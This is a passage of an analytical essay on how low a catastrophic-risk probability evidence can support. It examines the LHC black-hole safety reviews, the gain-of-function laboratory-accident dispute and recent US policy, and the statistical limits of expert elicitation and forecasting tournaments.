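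At each uncertain step they chose the assumption least favourable to safety, using the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. Only some white dwarfs can be used as evidence, because many have magnetic fields so strong that cosmic rays lose their energy before they hit. Johnson counts eight with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields.

Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, offer a further check, but their magnetic fields are even stronger. Giddings and Mangano proposed that cosmic rays might instead strike a star orbiting the neutron star and make neutral black holes, which would reach the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This check works best if the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly protons, but it has been weakened by measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, which have since pointed towards heavier nuclei. The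 white dwarf argument is more robust, and in the most dangerous five-dimensional case it holds even if every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published a critique of Giddings and Mangano's paper within weeks, proposing a kind of long-lived black hole that he thought the paper had not excluded. They replied that his scenario was inconsistent.

### From no significant risk to no possible risk

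Giddings and Mangano concluded that LHC black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), drew heavily on their work and said that the black holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee went further, calling the review "proof" and stating that it excluded "any possibility" of danger. As Johnson puts it, the risk was described as insignificant, then inconceivable, then impossible as the papers moved up the organisation, while the evidence stayed the same.

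A bound can support only the first wording. The danger is conceivable, since Giddings and Mangano needed a long paper to rule it out.

Ellis and colleagues also emphasised a simpler count, that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ across the visible universe. These figures do not address the hardest case, a neutral black hole, because nearly all of those collisions involve ordinary stars and planets, which it would pass through. A few pages later, the review explains the difference in speed between black holes produced by cosmic rays and those produced by the LHC, and cites the evidence from white dwarfs.

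It added new evidence on strangelets. RHIC had by then collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the mix of particles produced fitted the same simple model as the results for gold. The particles also had at least as wide a range of speeds as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets. These results make two of Kent's loopholes less plausible: the difference between gold and iron, and the odd distribution of speeds. Both loopholes remain open because the measurements cover only ordinary particles, and nobody has observed a strangelet.

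Johnson overstates his case in places. He writes that the 2008 reviewers abandoned the 2003 argument from evaporation, but Ellis and colleagues begin their discussion of black holes with it. He also faults the policy committee for citing the Sun, saying that Giddings and Mangano never relied on it, but they did for charged black holes. Neither mistake affects his main observation that CERN called the risk inconceivable in 2003 on the basis of one argument, and that when this argument was questioned, CERN commissioned another and reported the same certainty.

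He also looked at who the reviewers worked for. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz were at CERN, whose collider would later raise the same question about strangelets. CERN described its 2003 panel as independent, although one of its six members was a CERN physicist. The first version of the 2008 panel's report listed all five members in CERN's Theory Division, and a later version listed one of them at a Russian institute instead. Mangano sat on the 2008 panel, which relied on a paper he had written with Giddings. Giddings had no post at CERN while they were writing it, but in 2006 CERN had granted him a visiting position, which he took up in 2009.

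Few people outside particle physics can check collider safety calculations, and nearly all the qualified specialists have a stake in the machines. Physicists also remembered that the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after $2 billion had been spent on it. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who had examined the RHIC reports, complained that many colleagues seemed to care more about how their words would affect the public than about being completely objective. These pressures don't show that the physics is wrong, but a shared wish for a reassuring answer can act as a common-cause failure, because it makes every reviewer a little less likely to look hard for the same mistake.

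### How low a probability the three layers can support

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the machine, which is already more generous than Kent would allow. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose also that the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Then

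P(X | ¬A) < (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.15%.

If the argument turned out to be flawed, the chance of disaster would have to be less than about one in 670. Because no argument supported so low a figure, the paper called for more work by people from several disciplines before the LHC went ahead.

The best available argument for such a figure is the layered structure they praised, but layering helps most if the layers fail for different reasons.

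The first two layers are closely related. A black hole loses its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field pulls pairs of charged particles out of the vacuum. This rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. The overlap strengthens the safety case here, although shared principles normally weaken one. If those principles failed, black holes might not decay, but they would probably keep their charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. Only a failure that prevented decay but still let black holes lose their charge would be dangerous.

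Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which the Schwinger mechanism operates but Hawking radiation does not, but they noted how this might happen. The Schwinger mechanism operates outside the black hole's surface, while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it, so an unknown effect at the surface could block Hawking radiation without affecting the Schwinger mechanism. The second layer of the argument therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts Hawking radiation for this reason.

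The third layer is more plausibly independent. It depends on the black hole's gravitational pull on distant matter, the properties of ordinary matter and the observed ages of stars, none of which requires understanding the black hole's surface. But it still uses the same theories of extra dimensions to predict how often black holes form and how far their gravity reaches. Kent had similarly argued about RHIC that if theoretical expectations were wrong, the bounds drawn from nature might be wrong as well.

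Some made-up numbers illustrate how much the estimated risk depends on whether the safety arguments fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the LHC can make black holes, a one in 1,000 chance that they fail to decay, a one in ten chance that they then lose their charge, and a one in 1,000 chance that the argument from growth and dense stars also fails. The product is 10⁻⁹, or 6.5 expected deaths. Now suppose that if Hawking was wrong about decay, physicists would probably have misunderstood other things about gravity, so that the third argument has a one in ten chance of failing too. The product rises to 10⁻⁷, or 650 expected deaths. Many physicists would put the first probabilities far lower, and even if all three arguments fail, a black hole need not be dangerous. But reaching 10⁻¹⁵ this way would take much more confidence in each argument, and in their independence from one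 another, than the reviewers tried to justify.

The LHC first collided protons at 13 TeV, close to its design energy, in 2015. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist who opposed the machine, had calculated that its black holes might consume the Earth in a little over five years, a period that has now passed. The LHC's experiments have found no sign of microscopic black holes or extra dimensions, which makes it less likely that the collider can produce such black holes at all. The years of safe running provide little evidence against slower scenarios, because by Giddings and Mangano's calculation even a fast-growing black hole could spend tens of thousands of years inside the Earth before anyone was in danger. The ages of white dwarfs remain much better evidence against those scenarios than the collider's record.

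## Accident records and the dispute over gain-of-function research

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have accident records, but no equivalent of cosmic rays to show that their work is safe. Workers sometimes catch the diseases they study, often enough for analysts to estimate how frequently this first step towards a disaster happens. Analysts can then estimate how likely the remaining steps are to follow.

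Two sides in a dispute over influenza research used the same American accident records to estimate risk and reached very different results. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at up to one in 1,000 per laboratory per year (Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*). Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam who did some of the disputed work, expected an escape from his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years (Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*).

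### What a clean record can show

Suppose laboratories have worked for a total of *n* years without an infection. If the chance of an infection is *p* in each laboratory-year, and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻ⁿᵖ.

Statisticians usually set the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at the value of *p* that would produce no events in *n* trials only 5% of the time. The chance of no events is about *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

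The records in the dispute came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects accident reports from laboratories registered to handle "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010, an average of 292 laboratories a year were on the register, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. These laboratories reported 11 infections, none of them viral. By the rule of three, the rate of viral infections could be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻³ per laboratory-year, or about one in 700.

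Fouchier instead took the rate to be less than one in 2,044. But if it were exactly one in 2,044, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. Kent had found the same weakness in the collider bounds, and Lipsitch and Inglesby raised it against Fouchier's estimate in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They added that laboratories in several other countries had reported accidental viral infections, and that underreporting is normal. If laboratories report only half their infections, the upper limit on the infection rate doubles. It rises further if some of the 2,044 laboratory-years come from laboratories that handled no viruses, because those years provide no evidence about virus work.

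More years of data lower the limit only slowly. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, later extended the record to 4,067 laboratory-years (Klotz, in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*). He looked for infections that had gone unnoticed or unreported while the worker was free to leave the laboratory, and found ten, plus four possible cases, all bacterial. Because none were viral, the upper limit for viruses is about 7 × 10⁻⁴ such infections per laboratory-year. Doubling the years of data halved the limit, so lowering it to one in a million this way would take three million laboratory-years without such an infection.

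Software engineers had met the same obstacle with aircraft. A common target for a system whose failure could cause a crash is one failure per billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could demonstrate this by testing. The rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, and even 1,000 copies running in parallel would need 340 years. Installing several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

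Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If you know only that a system has run for some time without failing, you should give it only an even chance of running that long again. After a few thousand hours of successful tests, a claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore still rests almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

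Fouchier also pointed out that ten years of research on how influenza spreads between ferrets had caused no recorded infection. Klotz counted 14 institutions doing the most worrying kinds of influenza research. Even if all 14 had worked for the full ten years, 140 laboratory-years without a recorded infection would put the upper limit on the chance of infection at about 2% per laboratory per year.

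### From an infected worker to a pandemic

Gain-of-function research alters pathogens in ways that increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts, in order to predict how they might evolve and prepare defences (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The term entered public debate in 2011, when two American-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu became controversial (the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*). In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby defended the pause and offered a calculation as an example of what a proper risk assessment should contain.

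They began with the four infections that the CDC had recorded at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.2%. They then needed the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could control. A computer simulation had put this at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Taking the wider range,

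0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

which they rounded to between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Records from the US infectious disease institute's laboratories gave a higher figure. The laboratories had reported three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. With the same range for the chance of spread, this implies a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

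Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. The share of infected people who would die is much less certain. Lipsitch and Inglesby used 1% for a greatly weakened virus and 60% for one as deadly as H5N1 had been in confirmed human cases. In a population of 7 billion, these figures imply 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The original article gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which an erratum later corrected. The philosopher Michael Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) still quotes the old figures.

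Multiplying the tolls by the pandemic risk gives roughly 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Kent had guessed that the public would tolerate fewer than ten expected deaths over the whole life of the Brookhaven collider. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure were 100 times too high, the expected deaths from one laboratory would still exceed that limit within a year.

Their estimate could be too low or too high, and they listed several reasons. The four infections came from level 3 laboratories, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include work at levels 2 and 4, so the true rate at level 3 must be higher than 0.2%. The estimate could be too high because influenza laboratories often have extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. All four infections were also bacterial, so applying the rate to influenza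 assumes that workers catch viruses about as often as they catch bacteria.

### Thirty-three billion years

Fouchier began from the same CDC data but counted people. About 10,000 people a year had permission to work with select agents, so the data covered about 70,000 person-years over seven years, without a viral infection. He then multiplied the resulting estimate of infection risk by a factor for each precaution at his laboratory. The table uses the higher end of his range.

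| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Factor | Probability per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure prevent infection | 0.2 | 10⁻⁷ |
| An infection spreads if nobody intervenes | 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
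| Vaccine and drugs make the worker less infectious | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the yearly risk was 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or one escape every 33 billion years. Fouchier wrote that this risk could be called "negligible", since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

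The Earth's age has no bearing on whether a yearly risk is acceptable. But if the risk estimate were right, it would be fair to call the risk negligible, because even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would amount to only about 0.05 expected deaths a year.

Very little of that reassurance comes from the accident record. Leaving aside the 60% chance of spread, the factors in the table lower the risk by about three million times. Clinical studies of influenza vaccines and drugs support the two factors for preventing infection, which together lower it by about 14 times. The remaining reduction, about 200,000 times, comes from numbers that Fouchier assumed or reached by reasoning. He admitted that nobody had measured how much each safety measure helps, and he described his tenfold factor for equipment and training as an assumption. He believed that all his choices were conservative.

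Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that they were the opposite. They called the tenfold factor arbitrary and objected to using a round factor of 100 for quarantine without data. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice. For many pathogens, workers in the CDC's records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% rate partly measures infections that occurred despite them. This objection matters less for Fouchier's starting point, the absence of viral infections, but even there some of the workers may have had vaccines.

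From clinical data, they estimated that a vaccine and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, whereas Fouchier had used a factor of 100. Correcting that alone would multiply his final figure by 12 to 20.

### When one failure defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the factors together is correct only if each one still applies when the others have failed. Two of them, antiviral drugs and quarantine, work only if somebody notices the exposure. If nobody does, both fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

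Suppose there is a 10% chance that an exposure goes unnoticed, and leave everything else in Fouchier's calculation alone. Without drugs, infection is five times more likely. Without quarantine, spread is 100 times more likely. The risk per worker per year becomes

(0.9 × 3 × 10⁻¹²) + (0.1 × 3 × 10⁻¹² × 5 × 100) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

about 50 times his figure. Unnoticed exposures are only a tenth of the total but contribute 98% of the risk, so better drugs or stricter quarantine would hardly reduce it. With ten workers and a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people, expected deaths rise from 0.05 a year to about 2.4.

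This test favors Fouchier's estimate, because it keeps his hundredfold reduction in infectiousness even though a person whose infection went unnoticed would get no drugs. Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess was that a well-matched vaccine alone reduces infectiousness by a factor of 1.7. Using that figure for unnoticed exposures makes the total nearly 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate, or about 140 expected deaths a year in the worst case.

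The 10% figure has some support from a simulation, cited in Klotz and Sylvester's *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014), in which an escape had a 5% to 15% chance of going entirely undetected. Fouchier thought unnoticed exposures were unlikely in his laboratory because staff and electronic alarms monitor the equipment. However, a review that both sides cite found that most laboratory infections had no identifiable direct cause, and equipment alarms would not catch an accident in which the equipment worked normally.

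An accident outside the laboratory could bypass nearly every safeguard at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents at the CDC that became public in 2014, involving anthrax, Ebola and a dangerous strain of bird flu. In each, staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The people who received such material would not have been specially vaccinated or watched for symptoms, and nobody would have had a reason to quarantine them. Given Fouchier's 60% chance of spread and his halving for a less transmissible virus, his total holds only if mistakes of this kind infect someone much less than once in 10 billion years.

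The same problem arose in an official assessment. The US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a more than 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape from a planned laboratory in Kansas and cause an infection during the building's 50-year life. It later reduced the figure to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester report that a National Research Council committee rejected the new estimate, partly because of "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and partly because of how it treated dependencies between failures.

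Fouchier's estimate also depends on his reasoning being sound. For laboratories, unlike colliders, pooled accident records give at least a rough idea of the risk if the safety argument is wrong. Suppose Fouchier's reasoning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly mistaken, in which case the risk would be 0.01% a year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. This possibility alone adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ a year to the risk, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

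### What pooled records leave out

Fouchier was right that an average over hundreds of laboratories may be a poor guide to the risk at one of them. His staff worked with the virus only inside airtight cabinets, through fixed gloves, whereas ordinary level 3 laboratories use cabinets with an open front. His staff also received vaccines matched to the virus, and the laboratory checked their antibodies. A laboratory like this should be safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for its precautions, but they wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

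Accident records get shorter as they are narrowed to match a particular laboratory's conditions. Pooled records cover thousands of laboratory-years under mixed conditions, while one laboratory's own record may cover only ten years. By the rule of three, ten years without an infection can't exclude a rate of 30% a year. Any estimate for that laboratory far below the pooled rate therefore depends on an engineering argument about how well its extra precautions work.

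Klotz answered Fouchier by granting him his tenfold safety factor and seeing what followed. From the ten unnoticed or unreported infections in 4,067 laboratory-years, he took a basic rate of 0.246% a year. If *N* laboratories work for *Y* years and each has a yearly chance *p* of releasing a pathogen this way, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺʸ.

For 14 laboratories over five years, this comes to 16%. If every laboratory were ten times safer, it would be 1.7%, which Klotz still considered uncomfortably high. He doubted that laboratories could be that much safer. Human error caused between 67% and 79% of laboratory incidents, depending on the source, and he thought most of Fouchier's precautions guarded against mechanical failure. This criticism is a little unfair, since Fouchier also described training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs.

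Klotz's estimates vary widely with the records he uses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, keeps separate incident reports. Klotz found 13 unnoticed or unreported infections in them, which gave a rate of 1.6% to 2.8% a year, roughly five to ten times the rate from the select agent register. He suggested several explanations, including less careful work with less dangerous pathogens, but could not settle on one. Four of the 13 were latent tuberculosis infections that never became active disease. By "release", Klotz also means only that an infected person left the building, and Fouchier noted that such infections have seldom spread to anyone else.

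Critics of the research sometimes claimed more than their data supported. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that ten laboratories would cause a pandemic within ten years at up to 27%. They applied the first Kansas estimate, which concerned a livestock virus, to influenza laboratories and combined it with the highest value in their range for spread. They called this a worst case but "not improbable". Using the CDC's infection records, they estimated an 18% chance of at least one escape, before accounting for the chance that an escape would start a pandemic.

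The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was to people. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, and that H5N1 may kill far fewer than 60% of those it infects, because mild cases never reach a hospital and go uncounted. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the death rate unsettled and noted that Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, they wrote, the risk would fall by a factor of four but remain very high. The benefits would fall too, since the research was meant to reveal which natural viruses threaten people.

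Fouchier's last argument resembled the asteroid test. Influenza pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years, so he thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. His own estimate of the laboratory risk supports this conclusion, but that of his opponents Lipsitch and Inglesby does not. Their figures imply a combined risk of 0.14% to 1.4% a year for 14 laboratories, compared with about 3.3% for a natural pandemic. The natural risk would be about two to 24 times the laboratory risk, and the laboratories would add to the total.

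### Absolute and relative risk in the Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, the US government commissioned a full risk and benefit analysis from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which completed it in 2016. Gryphon also had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and reported most of its results as relative risks, comparing an altered virus with a natural one in the same laboratory.

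Comparing an altered virus with the original avoids some of the uncertainty. The risk from each virus is *a* × *s* × *d*, where *a* is the rate of accidental infections, *s* the chance that an infection spreads and *d* the number of deaths if it does. If both viruses are equally likely to infect a worker, *a* cancels when we divide one risk by the other. An analyst can then find that an alteration makes a virus ten times as risky without knowing whether accidents happen once in 100 years or once in 10,000. But the ratio doesn't show whether either risk is acceptable. A tenfold increase would matter little if the original risk were 10⁻¹⁵ and a great deal if it were 10⁻⁴.

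Gryphon's work also yielded an absolute range, which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie report in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research was American. The result was a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

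The top of Gryphon's range is 50 times the bottom. The range covers all American laboratories doing this work, so it implies a lower risk for each laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range does. Its bottom is still more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure for Rotterdam. The number of American laboratories can explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it must come from differences in how much each assessor assumed precautions reduce the risk, and accident records are too short to show which assessor was right.

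### American policy since 2025

President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on 5 May 2025. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and announced that it would suspend current funding (NIH's *Implementation Update*). As of September 2026, 40 projects had been on hold since the previous year, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

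On 20 July 2026, the government issued a permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces a 2024 policy on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that might have such an outcome must go to a single independent review body, which must confirm that it falls outside the ban. Privately funded work remains legal, but institutions that receive federal money must report it.

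The ban depends on what an experiment might produce, so officials can apply it without deciding whether Fouchier or his critics were right about accidents. It still requires a judgement of probability, because research counts as having the potential for a listed outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy gives no number for either phrase. Researchers and their institutions must prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits for the review body, but the policy sets no acceptable probability of a pandemic and no method for calculating the probability. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked in 2014 for quantitative assessments directed by people without a personal stake. The policy partly meets the request for independence by requiring that members of the review body have no conflicts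 of interest.

Huxiu reported that Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, told reporters the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Federal agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, whose newest entry is dated 16 November, included no such guidance from the NIH, and the projects were still on hold.

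A separate proposal could improve the accident record. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its rules from genetically altered material to natural pathogens that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or suspected laboratory infection, and every incident at the two highest containment levels, including potential exposures (NIH (2026)). The public comment period closed in October, and the NIH had not adopted the draft by mid-November. Better reporting would make the count of accidents more reliable, but analysts also need to know how many hours people worked to turn that count into a rate. Even if all of the roughly 285 laboratories on the select agent register reported perfectly and had no viral infections for ten years, the rule of three would still allow a rate of about one infection per 1,000 laboratories a year.

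## Structured expert judgement and forecasting experiments

When accident records are too short to give a reliable rate, governments often ask experts to estimate it. The formal procedure is called expert elicitation. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their field, often as probabilities. Whether such judgements can support a very low figure depends partly on the experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It also depends on pooling, which is how an analyst combines several people's probabilities into one.

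### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method for testing experts before relying on them. Nuclear safety authorities in Europe and the United States used it in the 1990s, and officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used it during a volcanic eruption that began in 1995.

The analyst writes two sets of questions. One set covers the quantities the client wants to know. The other consists of test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts do not. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 test questions each.

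For every quantity, an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values mark out four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call these expected proportions *p*₁ to *p*₄, and let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the proportions actually found in *n* test questions. The analyst calculates

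2*n* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

On ten test questions, an expert with one true answer in each outer interval and four in each middle interval scores 0.83. An expert with three in each outer interval and two in each middle interval scores 0.002, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 500 attempts.

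An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher when the expert's probabilities are more concentrated than a broad background distribution. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined judgement the best score on the test questions, and takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In a typical study among the 33, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

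The quantities of interest rarely become known, so researchers validate the method on the test questions. They calculate the weights from 80% of the questions, test the weighted combination on the other 20%, and repeat this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the count to 49 studies with 516 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in a million.

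The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Accepting lower calibration for narrower ranges usually makes sense for someone who wants a useful estimate, but less obviously for someone worried about the extremes.

Individual experts did much worse, with only 133 of the 516 passing a calibration test that a perfectly calibrated expert would pass 95% of the time. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary if all the members were equally skilled. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. By chance, this would happen in only two or three studies. Some experts are therefore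 consistently better than others, although a short test may not identify them reliably. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the weights of seven experts varied between zero and one depending on which 13 questions the analyst used.

### Discussion, and when to ask at all

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a structured discussion among the experts, which Cooke's model does not require. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. An organiser recruits a diverse group, and each member studies the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate. The members then see how their estimates compare and discuss the reasons for the differences with a facilitator. Each member then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. The discussion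 lets members share evidence and discover whether they have read the question differently, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the IDEA protocol on geopolitical events and found that it performed well against a simple average and a prediction market. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, and scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Such tests are possible because the events happen soon and are not especially rare.

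In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan says he thinks elicitation can help policymakers, but that they can also abuse it. He distinguishes topics on which experts' knowledge supports predictions from those on which it does not. A virologist may know a great deal about influenza and still have no good basis for predicting how often a colleague will fail to notice an infection. Morgan also considers verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate without numbers, which is a problem for any assessment that concludes only that a risk is "negligible". He wants organisers to test and revise their questions repeatedly, help experts consider all the relevant evidence, and account for overconfidence.

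He warns most plainly against treating elicitation as a cheap replacement for research. It should build on the best available analysis, and organisers should use it only when knowledge will otherwise remain too poor for a timely decision. By this standard, a poll of physicists would have been a bad substitute for Giddings and Mangano's calculations about black holes and white dwarfs, because the physicists' opinions would have been worth little without the calculations.

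### Testing a forecast of one in a million

Cooke's test questions can show whether the events an expert calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. Checking a probability of one in a million the same way would take millions of questions, more than any expert could answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million to each of many unrelated events, but the events actually happen ten times as often. By the rule of three, about 300,000 questions must resolve to give a 95% chance of seeing even one event. One event would not prove the forecaster wrong, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of seeing at least one in that many questions. Distinguishing a rate of one in a million from two in a million, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, takes about 16 million questions.

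| Probability the forecaster states | Questions needed to see one event if the true rate is ten times higher | Questions needed to detect a true rate twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 16,000 |
| 1 in a million | 300,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in a billion | 300 million | 16 billion |

Asking 300,000 questions at a rate of one a day would take more than 800 years. Recruiting more forecasters does not help much, because everyone who answers the same question is tested on the same event. The events also have to be unrelated, and the answers to a thousand questions about AI might all depend on how fast the technology advances.

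Payments for accuracy give forecasters little incentive to think carefully about very small probabilities. Organisers often pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. Under the common quadratic rule, someone who believes *p* but states *q* loses, on average, (*q* − *p*)² of the stake compared with stating *p*. A forecaster who believes one in a million and says one in 1,000 therefore loses about one millionth of the stake, or a tenth of a cent on a stake of $1,000.

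Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accepted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, then helped run a tournament designed with these difficulties in mind.

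### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts who worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate change, and the rest were superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions.

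Karger described the design in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. He called the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, and did not claim that it represented experts in general. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in human extinction, so the experts may have been more worried about it than colleagues who did not take part.

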